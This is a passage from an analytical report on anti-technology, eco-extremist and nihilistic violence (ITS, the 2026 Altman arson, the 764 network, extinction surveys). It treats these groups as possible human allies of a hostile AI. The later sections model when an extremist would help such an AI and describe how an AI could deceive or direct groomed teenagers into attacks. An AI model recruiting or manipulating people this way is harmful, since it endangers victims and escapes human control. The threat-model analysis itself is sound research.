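The Mexican group Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS, roughly "individuals tending towards the wild") announced itself in 2011 and borrowed heavily from Kaczynski. On 8 August that year, its parcel bomb exploded at a campus of the private university Tec de Monterrey just outside Mexico City. It injured Armando Herrera, who ran a centre for bringing technology to market, and Alejandro Aceves, a robotics researcher.

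ITS targeted nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, partly because it feared an accident. Its members wrote that tiny machines able to copy themselves might escape human control and consume the living world. The idea came from the American engineer Eric Drexler, who described it in 1986. By 2004, before the ITS attacks, Drexler was arguing that molecular manufacturing didn't need self-copying machines, and he no longer considered the scenario a necessary danger.

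The group's other reason did not depend on whether the technology was safe. ITS believed that with nanotechnology, engineers would begin to remake living things from the inside and so finish domesticating nature. It listed artificial intelligence, robotics and biotechnology as parts of the same project, so it would have opposed even an AI that worked perfectly.

ITS then moved away from Kaczynski as its members stopped believing in the revolution he had wanted. In 2014 they joined other groups under the name Reacción Salvaje ("wild reaction"), which dissolved a year later. The initials ITS returned in 2016, standing for a slightly different name, with cells claiming attacks in several countries. In their communiqués, the cells mocked the hope of saving anyone, now treated any human being as a legitimate target, and welcomed the thought of human extinction. This outlook, whose adherents expect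 to lose, is now known as eco-extremism.

ITS counts as extinctionist only after this change. The change also makes the group harder to assess, because ITS claimed responsibility for deaths that other people had caused.

| What ITS or an allied cell claimed | What investigators or courts found |
|---|---|
| The parcel bomb at the Tec de Monterrey, 2011 | Prosecutors found the remains of a message from the group at the scene |
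| The shooting of Ernesto Méndez Salinas, a biotechnologist in Cuernavaca, 2011 | Local investigators treated it as an attempted car theft |
| The death of Lesvy Osorio on a university campus in Mexico City, 2017 | A court convicted her boyfriend of killing her |
| A parcel bomb that injured Óscar Landerretche, chairman of Chile's state copper company, 2017 | A court convicted one man, Camilo Gajardo, of this and other attacks |
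| A bomb left in a park in Edinburgh, 2018, which did not explode | Nikolaos Karvounakis, a Greek man living in the city, pleaded guilty |

ITS claimed the Méndez killing more than a year after it happened, which took no effort and made the group look deadlier. The Osorio claim was worse, because it gave her killer a way to blame someone else. An assessor who relied on the communiqués would overestimate both what the group could do, by counting the deaths it claimed, and how many members it had, by counting signatures. The claims from Chile and Edinburgh were true, but in each case the court convicted only one man.

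### Three grievances and three milieus

In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano groups these cases together as anti-technology extremism and distinguishes three kinds of grievance. Material grievances are about lost work, exploitation and inequality. Ontological grievances are about what it means to be human, and people who hold them feel that machines have taken away their purpose or their control over their lives. Existential grievances come from the belief that technology threatens the survival of humanity, nature or civilisation.

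Lubrano finds hostility to technology in three movements. Insurrectionary anarchists see technology as a way for states and companies to dominate people. Two such anarchists, Alfredo Cospito and Nicola Gai, shot the head of an Italian nuclear engineering company in the leg in 2012. Eco-extremists such as ITS attack technology because they believe it destroys wild nature. Eco-fascists attack it to hasten the collapse of the present order.

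People who would otherwise be enemies can share a hatred of technology. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, describes anti-technology extremism as a flexible ideological current without a unified movement. Its adherents have given up on regulating technology and want techno-industrial society to collapse. GNET, an academic network that studies extremism and technology, adds that they tend to see technology as one self-sustaining "mega-machine". That belief makes almost anyone a possible target, since they see both a robotics lecturer and a power company as parts of the machine.

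The label "anti-tech extremism" can be applied too broadly. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* opens with the Zizians, the militant vegan group led by Ziz, as an example of growing concern about such extremism. The people whose deaths prosecutors have linked to the group include a landlord and a border patrol agent, but no AI developer.

### Extending the account to AI

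A terrorism scholar extended Lubrano's account in 2026 to explain why AI in particular might lead to violence. Most research on AI and terrorism asks how terrorists might use AI or how governments might use it against them. The scholar asks instead what AI does to the conditions in which people turn violent, and finds grievances in three areas of life:

- **The economy.** Workers lose jobs or status, and towns that host data centres bear higher electricity prices and strained water supplies, while most of the profit goes elsewhere.
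- **The state.** Governments fail to control AI companies, or use AI themselves for surveillance and killing.
- **Personal life.** AI systems weaken communities, or directly injure someone, as when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions.

The grievances get worse when nobody is clearly accountable. When an algorithm refuses a claim for benefits, its designers may never have heard of the claimant, and the official who signs the letter may not understand the decision. People who can't tell who is responsible may turn their anger on someone visible, or on a building. The grievances also get worse because AI spreads faster than courts, regulators and retraining schemes can respond. People are more likely to consider illegitimate ways of objecting if they think every legitimate one is closed to them.

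The scholar recognises that fear of extinction fits awkwardly into this scheme. The other grievances concern harm that people have suffered or believe they have suffered. A person who fears that AI will kill everyone is angry about something that hasn't happened yet, so their willingness to act depends on how credible they find the prediction. Such a person might choose targets based on what an attack would delay. The scholar also worries about researchers at AI companies who come to believe they have helped build a catastrophe, but knows of no case in which one planned violence.

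One objection is that the causes are common but the violence is rare. The scholar estimates that hundreds of millions of people have such grievances and that less than a handful have allegedly attacked. If 200 million people had a grievance and four attacked, that would be one in 50 million. The scholar replies that grievance is necessary for the violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable, but it means the theory is little help in predicting who will attack. It may be more useful for deciding which people and places need protection.

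The accountability gap also poorly explains the two attacks in April 2026 that the scholar uses to introduce the argument. One victim ran an AI company and the other had publicly supported a data centre. Neither was a stand-in for a decision-maker the attackers couldn't find. They were in danger because they were easy to identify as responsible and easy to reach at home.

### The attacks of April 2026

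Early on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, and left a note under his doormat that read "No Data Centers". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved a data centre in his district that he supported, according to Good Morning America. Local opposition to such projects was widespread, but Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that it had never turned violent before. Gibson still supported the project after the shooting. Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" and had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported on it that month.

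The note is the only public evidence of a motive. A neighbour worried about electricity bills could have written it just as easily as someone opposed to all technology, and it contains no view about humanity.

The second attack was four days later at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the government's account in an FBI agent's sworn affidavit. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owned, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a three-part document. Nobody was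 hurt.

The document reveals more about Moreno-Gama's motive than the Indianapolis note does about the gunman's. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He added that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example", and he listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discussed the danger of AI. In the third, a letter to Altman, he wrote that if Altman survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama had also written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably lead to human extinction.

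That fear is common among people who have never hurt anyone. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the accused man had joined the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, about two years earlier. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. A moderator had flagged one as "ambiguous". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, both condemned the attack.

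Two days after the fire, police arrested two other people on suspicion of negligent discharge, over a shot allegedly fired towards the same property. Negligent discharge is a crime of carelessness, so the incident is weak evidence of a campaign against Altman.

### The case against Moreno-Gama

Moreno-Gama faces two prosecutions. The state charges include attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack* (2026). The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The firearm charge is for the Molotov cocktail, because federal law counts incendiary devices as firearms. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI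 Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

He pleaded not guilty in the state case in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). According to Newsday, she told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, and she blamed his actions on a mental health crisis. She told the court that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. Prosecutors complained that most of the doctor's report they received was blacked out, Courthouse News reports.

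*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had called the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. Investigators thought she might be an accomplice, but the request is weak evidence of a conspiracy. The article also reports that a housekeeper had found a gun in a room registered to the suspect.

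At a hearing on 8 July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. The court heard that Moreno-Gama's diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of a trial. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). She said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. As of December 2026, no verdict in either case is publicly known, nor is any later attack on an AI executive's home.

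The document would remain relevant even if the defence proves psychosis, because a very ill man can still travel from Texas with a list of addresses. But psychosis would make his case weaker evidence about the many people who share his opinion about AI and are not ill. Treating them all as suspects could itself push some towards violence.

### AI as the enemy

If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama tried to kill a man because he thought AI would end humanity. His stated fear is what extinctionists hope for, so he would be very unlikely to help an AI he knew to be hostile. The same is true of Kaczynski, who dreaded rule by machines, and of early ITS, which wanted to stop engineers from building them. A security service may reasonably group these people with the Palm Springs bomber, because all of them are dangerous to strangers, but an estimate of how many allies a hostile AI might find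 should count them separately.

An AI could still get their help by deception. It might pose as a fellow activist and supply a grievance and the name of a target, but anyone who acted on the message would be helping the AI unknowingly.

A harder case is someone who hates civilisation enough to welcome its destruction by anything, even an AI. Kaczynski wrote that revolutionaries would have to use some modern technology, but should use it only to attack the technological system. A follower could reason that a hostile AI was the most powerful tool of that kind, and that it would stop working once it had wrecked the power grids and factories it needed.

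The plan depends on the AI's failing to survive. Suppose the follower gives today's world a value of 0, a wild world without machines a value of 1, and a world run by machines a value of $-L$. If $p$ is the chance that the AI perishes along with industry, helping it makes sense only when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If rule by machines is as bad as the wild world is good, $L$ is 1 and the follower needs better than even odds of getting the wild world. If it is four times as bad, they need more than 80 per cent. Those odds look unrealistic. Almost any aim an AI might have would require electricity and working hardware, so a system capable of bringing down civilisation would have good reason to secure its own supplies first, which would leave standing the part of industrial society that Kaczynski hated most.

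A pessimist might help an AI that a more hopeful enemy of technology would fight. Kaczynski thought that without a revolution, the world was heading for machine rule or something equally bad. Someone who is sure of that doesn't think helping the AI puts a tolerable future at risk, so they need only compare $p$ with $q$, the chance that industrial society collapses in time without the AI's help. If they put $q$ at 2 per cent and $p$ at 5 per cent, helping looks worthwhile, even though they expect it to fail 19 times out of 20.

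Eco-fascists have less reason to gamble on a hostile AI, because they want their own people to inherit the land and the AI would not spare them. They would be unreliable allies at best, since some might welcome the early stages of a collapse that an AI caused, then turn against it once they understood that it meant to kill everyone.

The most likely exception is someone who thinks as ITS did after 2016. Its members no longer expected wild nature to win, and they wanted to hurt people regardless. Someone who thinks this way no longer cares what is left afterwards, so the prospect of machines surviving would not necessarily stop them from helping an AI. Some would still refuse because machines disgust them. Others might accept help from anything that killed people, and this report would then classify them as nihilists rather than anti-technological or ecological extremists. No attacker from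 any of these milieus is known to have tried to help an AI against humanity.

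## Nihilistic violent extremism and the 764 network

The nihilistic class consists of people who want to do harm and don't care what is left afterwards. The FBI has a similar official category, nihilistic violent extremism (NVE), and had well over a thousand NVE cases open in November 2026. The best-known cases involve 764, an online network whose members, many of them teenagers, coerce children and glorify violence. A related group calls itself No Lives Matter. If its members meant the name literally, and most of the people in the FBI's cases agreed with them, a hostile AI would have many potential allies.

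### What the FBI means by the term

The terrorism researcher Jacob Ware noted in Lawfare that the term "nihilistic violent extremism" (NVE) first appeared in court documents in March 2025. *Statement of Kash Patel* (Patel, 2026), the FBI director's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, defines NVE as violence, or the threat of it, in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse by spreading chaos. He named NVE and anarchist violence as the greatest domestic extremist threats facing the United States.

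The definition concerns the collapse of society, which falls far short of human extinction. Someone who wants governments and cities to fall may expect to survive. The definition also requires hatred, so it fits the Palm Springs bomber's efilism poorly.

In practice the FBI has applied the label widely. The people it covers include extortionists, hackers, mass shooters, producers of child abuse images and neo-Nazis influenced by Satanism, according to *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* (Clifford, 2026). Ware's example is a 16-year-old who seriously wounded two students at his school and then killed himself. The boy had praised far-right killers online and engaged with a comment containing a phrase common among incels, men who resent women for rejecting them. Neither influence seemed to be his main motive, and Ware thought the FBI would probably have investigated him as a nihilistic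 violent extremist had he lived.

### How 764 began and how it works

Bradley Cadenhead, a 15-year-old in Texas, founded 764 in 2020 and named it after his ZIP code. He and someone he had met through the game Minecraft ran it on Discord, a chat platform popular with video-game players. 764 grew out of similar groups and had between 200 and 400 followers. In 2023 Cadenhead pleaded guilty to nine child-pornography charges and received a sentence of up to 80 years. By then others had copied his methods, so the network survived without him.

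764 is part of the Com, short for "the Community", a loose collection of online groups. Their members commit cybercrime, extort children and other vulnerable people, and carry out violence offline. Groups form and break up quickly, and one person may belong to several or lead more than one. The Com has no central leadership that could order its members to stop, and when a group's founder is arrested, someone else may take over.

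According to an advisory from the FBI's Boston office, summarised in IANS's *US* (2026), offenders usually befriend vulnerable people online, then manipulate and blackmail them into increasingly harmful acts. Victims are typically between 10 and 17, though investigators have found some as young as nine.

Members of 764 can rise only by outdoing one another in sadism and violence, according to *From sextortion to violence*, an analysis by ISD, a research organisation that tracks extremism. ISD thinks this competition has probably helped push the network's American members towards violence offline. Many groups admit newcomers only after they commit and record a crime, which gives the group proof of commitment and leverage over them. Some members lead or make propaganda, others extort victims, and others commit violence on instruction. Those who follow instructions are often minors, and some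 were victims before they were offenders.

Much of the network's imagery comes from the Order of Nine Angles, an occult neo-Nazi movement, and from neo-Nazi accelerationists, who want to speed up society's collapse so that white supremacists can take over. (They are separate from the accelerationists who want faster AI development.) New Zealand's government regards 764 as a "nexion" of the Order, the Order's word for a local cell or independent group. But 764 admits people of any race, and members who aren't white also use Nazi symbols. Many of these members seem to use the symbols to shock, since the Nazi programme would exclude them.

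Police in 33 countries made at least 295 publicly known arrests linked to the Com between February 2020 and May 2026. Among the 229 people whose age is known, the median age at arrest was 19. About 95 per cent of those whose sex is on record were male. The median age of known victims was 13. Most offenders had been active for years before their arrest, and courts often seal cases against minors, so the typical member probably starts well before age 19.

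Those 295 people had 5,375 known victims, a count that includes 143 animals and 76 damaged properties. About a third of the total were extorted, and another third were targets of hoax emergency calls meant to bring armed police to their door. Most of the rest were victims of cybercrime. At least 22 people died. The true totals are almost certainly higher, but the known cases mostly involve coercion and harassment rather than killing.

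### Reconciling the FBI's figures

The FBI has published several counts since 2025, and they don't all cover the same thing.

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 250 investigations | 764 |
| September 2025 | More than 1,700 investigations | All domestic terrorism, including NVE |
| December 2025 | More than 350 investigations | 764 and other NVE groups |
| November 2026 | More than 1,474 pending cases | NVE |

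The December figure appears in *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), a report by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska. Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, gave the November figure at the House Homeland Security Committee's *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland* hearing. IANS reports that he put the increase during 2026 at about 85 per cent.

If both figures counted the same cases, the increase from 350 to 1,474 would be 321 per cent. Working backwards from Raia's percentage gives the number of cases that should have been pending when the year began:

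$$\frac{1{,}474}{1.85} \approx 797$$

This is more than twice the December figure. The most likely explanation is that the December figure covers investigations tied to 764 and similar groups, while Raia's covers everyone the FBI suspects of NVE, including people who belong to no group. The earlier counts fit this explanation. In May 2025, ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025) reported more than 250 investigations into 764, so a rise to 350 by December would be unremarkable. Phillips (2025), in *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated*, quotes Patel saying that "a large chunk" of the 1,700 cases were NVE. About 800 cases would be 47 per cent of that total, and 350 would be 21 per cent.

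This is an inference, because IANS gives no breakdown by group. The 85 per cent might also refer to newly opened cases, which would invalidate the calculation above. Either way, the two figures together don't show that nihilistic violence quadrupled in a year.

Even the 85 per cent partly reflects how hard the FBI is looking for cases. It has set up a dedicated unit that combines specialists in counterterrorism and in crimes against children, and agents may be moving older cases into a category that is less than two years old. Patel reported in September 2025 that the bureau had opened cases at a rate 300 per cent higher than a year earlier. If he meant NVE cases, he was comparing them with a period before the label was in public use.

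All of these numbers count investigations, which are neither attacks nor convictions. An investigation may involve several suspects or end without charges.

### Prosecutions and terrorist listings

Canada listed 764 as a terrorist entity in December 2025, which gave its authorities more legal tools against the network. According to NCITE, Canada was the first country to do so. New Zealand designated the Order of Nine Angles the same month. The United States had made no similar designation when NCITE published its report, and this limited the charges its prosecutors could bring. In April 2025, American authorities arrested two alleged leaders of 764, a 21-year-old living in Greece and a 20-year-old in North Carolina, and charged them with running an international child-exploitation enterprise.

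Some prosecutors have nevertheless used terrorism laws. A US federal case includes a charge of conspiring to provide material support to terrorists, and prosecutors in Alabama and Florida have also brought terrorism charges. Dutch prosecutors treat No Lives Matter as a terrorist organisation and are trying its alleged founder for terrorism. In Britain, Cameron Finnigan, an 18-year-old member of 764, pleaded guilty to offences including possessing a document useful to terrorists.

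In May 2026 Swedish prosecutors charged an 18-year-old man with 77 offences allegedly committed online, including attempted murder. A 14-year-old boy who stabbed an elderly man in Stockholm had identified the defendant as the person who blackmailed him into the attack. The prosecutors have described the case as a possible pilot case on whether someone can commit serious violent crimes remotely through an online network.

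Clifford warns that official attention can also help these groups. He has seen people tied to 764 boast that the authorities now consider them as much of a terrorist threat as Islamic State or al-Qaeda. Notoriety brings status in the network, so a terrorist listing may attract recruits, although it also makes members easier to prosecute.

### What the members want

These groups sound extinctionist, but their slogans are poor evidence of what members want, because members compete to sound extreme. Clifford notes that No Lives Matter and Maniacs Murder Cult, another group in the same network, call themselves "misanthropic" far more often than "nihilistic".

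Offenders have given investigators and courts more ordinary reasons. Cadenhead said he extorted people for money and for "power over the individuals". The judge in Finnigan's case cited psychiatric evidence that Finnigan wanted belonging and status and was fascinated by violence. Ronndog Keefe, a New Zealander who received five years and four months in prison in 2025, had repeatedly told a woman online that he wanted to commit a mass attack to become notorious, and she reported him. The boy who attacked the man in Stockholm called the network one of his only experiences of belonging. Another Swedish 14-year-old, who stabbed a woman in Borås, said he had wanted to feel part of the group.

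None of these is a wish for humanity to end. Defendants hoping for leniency have reason to present themselves as lonely or frightened, and courts have not always believed them. The court rejected Keefe's claim that members of 764 had coerced him. Finnigan's judge accepted that the network had given him a sense of identity but found that he had played a prominent and active part in it. Still, the judges who rejected these excuses found that the young men wanted recognition, and did not find a hidden extinctionist doctrine behind the excuses.

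Research that relies less on offenders' own accounts supports the same conclusion. *Constructing Offender Typologies From Judicial Data* sorted sexual extortion court cases by what the offenders had done. It treats 764 cases as a small, severe subgroup that neither money nor image collecting can explain, and suggests that domination, control and thrill-seeking deserve more attention. The study is exploratory and infers motives from behaviour. In the advisory that IANS describes, the FBI cautions that some participants act for sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging, and says that it assesses each case individually.

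Many members seem to hate people in general, and some talk of burning everything down. But members who want status need other people to grant it. The Borås attacker, for example, livestreamed the stabbing to viewers who urged him on. Human extinction would end any chance of status, even for an attacker who expects to die, because nobody would be left to watch or remember him.

### Whether the category is useful

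Clifford, who analyses threats for the security company Recorded Future, wants to abolish the category of nihilistic violent extremism. He mainly objects that it groups unlike people together because they use the same chat rooms. Most members of 764 have no political or social cause, so they don't meet the FBI's definition. No Lives Matter does have a cause, neo-Nazi accelerationism, but the FBI already had a category for that. In 2024 No Lives Matter publicly broke with 764, complaining that it was too interested in Satanism and paedophilia and not committed enough to the ideology.

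He also thinks the label can hide an attacker's ideology. After two attackers opened fire at the Islamic Center of San Diego on 18 May 2026, some news outlets linked the shooting to NVE. The 75-page manifesto attributed to the attackers mentions nihilism once, as something to fight against. Both writers call themselves neo-Nazi accelerationists.

The journalist Ken Klippenstein suspects that the term was meant to hide ideology. In *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*, he calls it a euphemism that the Trump administration wanted in order to shift attention away from right-wing and white nationalist violence. An article in Just Security calls this criticism overstated and says the term probably took years to develop. It cites a preliminary review by NCITE, which found more than two dozen arrests from the preceding few years that would fit the new category. This is a fair answer to the suspicion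 that officials invented the problem in 2025, but it doesn't answer Clifford, because each of those arrests might fit an older category better.

A stronger defence is that some killers fit no older category. ISD's *Online radicalization and the nexus to violence in the US* examined attacks and foiled plots linked to extremism in 2024 and found that the deadliest had no tie to a traditional extremist ideology and came instead from looser online subcultures. ISD's *Terror without ideology* (2025) also connects stabbings in Sweden and the attack in Southport, England, to nihilistic online communities. An investigator looking only for a doctrine could miss such people or mistake a borrowed slogan for a belief.

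Clifford also argues that the phrase contradicts itself, since nihilists believe in no values while extremists, by the US government's definition, pursue goals. That is a reason to rename the category, but it doesn't show that the people in it have nothing in common.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Argentino, in *Beyond the Headlines*, uses the term after more than three years of observing the Com from inside, but he too complains that it has become a catch-all. Experts also warned PolitiFact about overuse. On a Lawfare podcast, Ware called the term both a danger and an opportunity, and he separates groups like 764 from the "true crime community", an online following for mass killers. Most of these writers agree that many members of 764 care more about status than doctrine, but they dispute whether such people should count as violent extremists.

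Clifford has the better argument about 764 and No Lives Matter, and his critics are right that some attackers would remain in the nihilistic category if both groups were classified elsewhere. The category is little help in judging who might side with a hostile AI. People who want white supremacists to rule after a collapse need survivors, and those who extort children for status need an audience. Only someone who wants destruction and needs neither survivors nor an audience belongs in the category, and nobody knows how many of the 1,474 cases involve such a person.

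### Easy to recruit but hard to rely on

Members of these networks are unusually easy for a stranger to reach and direct. Many are adolescents who spend much of their lives online and have few people offline who would notice a change in them. They meet through games and chat groups, where they may know one another only by username, and some have committed violence because someone they had never met told them to. An AI system could communicate with them in the same way and take the place of the person giving the orders, without needing a body or an ideology.

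But a boy who stabs a stranger because someone online flattered or blackmailed him has been duped or coerced, whoever gave the orders. He doesn't know what his attack is for, and he could follow a hostile AI's orders without knowing they came from one. These networks therefore add many more unwitting or unwilling helpers than allies. Protecting children from grooming would reduce the number of such helpers, while arguing with them about extinction would not.

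Most members would be unreliable as knowing partners. Like the Palm Springs bomber, they want an audience, so they record their crimes and show them to others. They also betray one another. After the attack in Borås, members of the boy's own group claimed to have reported him to the police for amusement. Argentino, quoted by PolitiFact, says that nihilistic extremists favour cheap, chaotic attacks that use up the authorities' resources. Such attacks would prepare them poorly for months of patient work. Few teenagers have money or access to sensitive workplaces. The Com's hackers have more useful skills, but those who hack for money would be working for pay rather than out of conviction.

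The exceptions would be a few members who sincerely hate people and no longer care about having an audience. Some feared figures in the network are in their twenties, and at least one was middle-aged, so not all of them will grow out of it. Like the later members of ITS, these people might not mind machines replacing humanity. An AI would have trouble identifying them, as the police do, because many others in the network say the same things to impress their friends.

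## How many people want humanity to end

Some surveys seem to show that millions of people would welcome a catastrophe. When Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,001 Americans for *Who knowingly shares false information online?*, 17 per cent agreed that they fantasised about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity, a share equivalent to more than 45 million American adults. Efilism may have only a few hundred adherents. This gap comes partly from the wording of the questions and partly from people who didn't mean their answers.

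### Four things that surveys blur

A person can decline to call human extinction bad, think it would be good, say they would cause it, or do something to cause it. Each of these groups is probably much smaller than the one before. Somebody may decline to call extinction bad because nobody would be left to mind it. Benatar thinks extinction would be an improvement but would not kill anyone to bring it about. An efilist who says they would press the red button risks nothing by saying so. Bartkus is one of very few people who have acted.

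Careless reporting makes the confusion worse. Political scientists have asked people in surveys whether they agree that, when they think about political and social institutions, they can't help thinking "just let them all burn". Darrach (2020), in *Chaos Theory*, reports that 40 per cent of respondents "did not disagree", which includes everyone who gave a neutral answer. When Littrell and colleagues used a nearly identical statement, 21 per cent agreed.

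The headline of Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, has a similar fault. In that poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The voters described as not caring had only left AI out of their two most important issues. Someone worried about the rent and a sick parent could do that and still be horrified by extinction.

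### Whether people think extinction would be bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 143 of them (78 per cent) said bad. The other 40 said "not bad", which does not show that they thought extinction would be good, because the question did not offer that answer. The researchers also used a seven-point scale, which ran only from "definitely not bad" to "definitely bad".

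Answers on that scale averaged 5.6, with a standard deviation of 2.1. For answers to be spread that widely around that average, at least 12 per cent of the sample must have chosen a point below the middle, so the people who said "not bad" weren't all nearly undecided. Participants who expected a worse future tended to find extinction less bad, as did those who were less optimistic in general. Some of the 40 may just have been gloomy about where humanity is heading.

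In larger experiments, Schubert and colleagues asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Other participants ranked versions in which the catastrophe made people sterile or killed zebras. The researchers expected people to rank no catastrophe as best and the total catastrophe as worst.

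| Who ranked the outcomes | What the catastrophe did | Number of people | Gave the expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults | Killed people | 257 | 83% |
| British adults | Made people sterile | 252 | 83% |
| British adults | Killed zebras | 246 | 90% |
| American adults | Killed people | 164 | 88% |
| American adults | Made people sterile | 167 | 92% |
| American adults | Killed zebras | 172 | 92% |
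| Oxford students | Killed people | 99 | 66% |
| Oxford students, told that any survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | Killed people | 97 | 85% |
| People devoted to preventing existential risks | Killed people | 31 | 90% |

Of the 99 Oxford students, 34 per cent gave some other order, but most of the other possible orders don't express a wish for extinction. A student who thought the world overcrowded might have put the death of 80 per cent first. Another might have preferred no catastrophe but thought it kinder for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to live on among the ruins. Only someone who put everyone's death first would be an extinctionist. The 34 per cent would include all three kinds of student, as well as any who misread the instructions.

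Misreading is probably common. All 31 people in the last row had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, yet three of them gave an unexpected order. About 10 per cent of the British adults gave an unexpected order for zebras, and few of them are likely to have wanted zebras to die out. If a similar share made mistakes when ranking human deaths, unusual opinions of every kind about people would account for about 7 percentage points of the unexpected orders in Britain and 5 in the United States.

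Some of the Oxford students' answers seem to reflect a real opinion, but one that depends on how they expect the future to go. Among students who read that humanity would go on to a future without war, crime or depression, 15 per cent gave an unexpected order, compared with 34 per cent otherwise. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance. It suggests that many of the unusual rankings came from pessimism about the future, which an efilist could share but which better prospects might remove.

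The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants people to die out without anyone being killed, so the results for sterility are relevant to it. Removing the deaths did not make extinction noticeably more attractive. When the catastrophe only made people sterile, British adults were no more likely to depart from the expected order, and American adults were slightly less likely to. The movement would object that a catastrophe gives nobody a choice, and these experiments didn't test voluntary extinction.

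*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought that preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but people thought it would have to be around 30 per cent before prevention became society's highest priority. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, also by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, found that people preferred a small humanity that lasted a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter-lived one.

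Most people, then, want humanity to continue, even if they don't put its survival above everything else. But a median can't tell us how many people hope it will end, because it would be the same whether they were one in 100 or one in 10,000.

### Whether people think it would be good

A direct question can also be ambiguous. In Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres invited philosophy students and professors to take a survey of roughly 50 questions, including whether they agreed that "a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good". A reader pointed out that this could mean either that a world without people would be better than nothing or that it would be better than a world with people. Only someone who believes the latter is an extinctionist.

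Another philosopher who took the survey complained that nobody knows enough about the consequences to say whether the world would be better without people. An honest respondent might therefore choose the neutral answer, and a careless reader could count that as not calling extinction bad. The survey was also open to anyone in the field willing to spend 15 minutes on it, so it would tend to attract people especially interested in extinction.

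Polls of the public more often ask whether extinction is likely than whether people want it. A quarter of Americans think climate change is very or somewhat likely to cause it, according to YouGov. In a separate YouGov survey, 24 per cent agreed that population control should be compulsory if voluntary methods fail, and 48 per cent disagreed. The statement comes from the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who warned that humanity might "breed itself into oblivion", so people who agree with it may want to limit births to help humanity survive rather than to end it.

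Some people welcome the end of the world for religious reasons but do not want humanity to end. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a survey of 1,409 American adults led by the psychologist Matthew Billet. Nearly one in three expected the world to end in their lifetime. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to view the end more positively than others did, because they saw it as a necessary step towards something better. Nonreligious people rarely saw anything good in it. A believer who looks forward to the Last Judgement expects God to bring it about and the faithful to live on afterwards. Counting such believers as extinctionists would wrongly add tens of millions of people to the total.

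Better evidence may come from *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute project funded by the US National Science Foundation until April 2028. The institute plans nationally representative surveys and experiments on human extinction, and the proposal raises the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it.

### The Need for Chaos

The statement about a natural disaster comes from a questionnaire that measures the "Need for Chaos", a wish to destroy the established order and begin again. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) developed the questionnaire in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, using a sample of 1,004 Americans. They tried 11 statements and kept seven. The average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most people rejected most of the statements.

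Littrell and colleagues used six of the seven, and these were the shares of their respondents who agreed or strongly agreed:

| Statement, paraphrased | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I think "just let them all burn" about political institutions | 21.0% |
| Society is beyond fixing and we must tear it down and start over | 20.6% |
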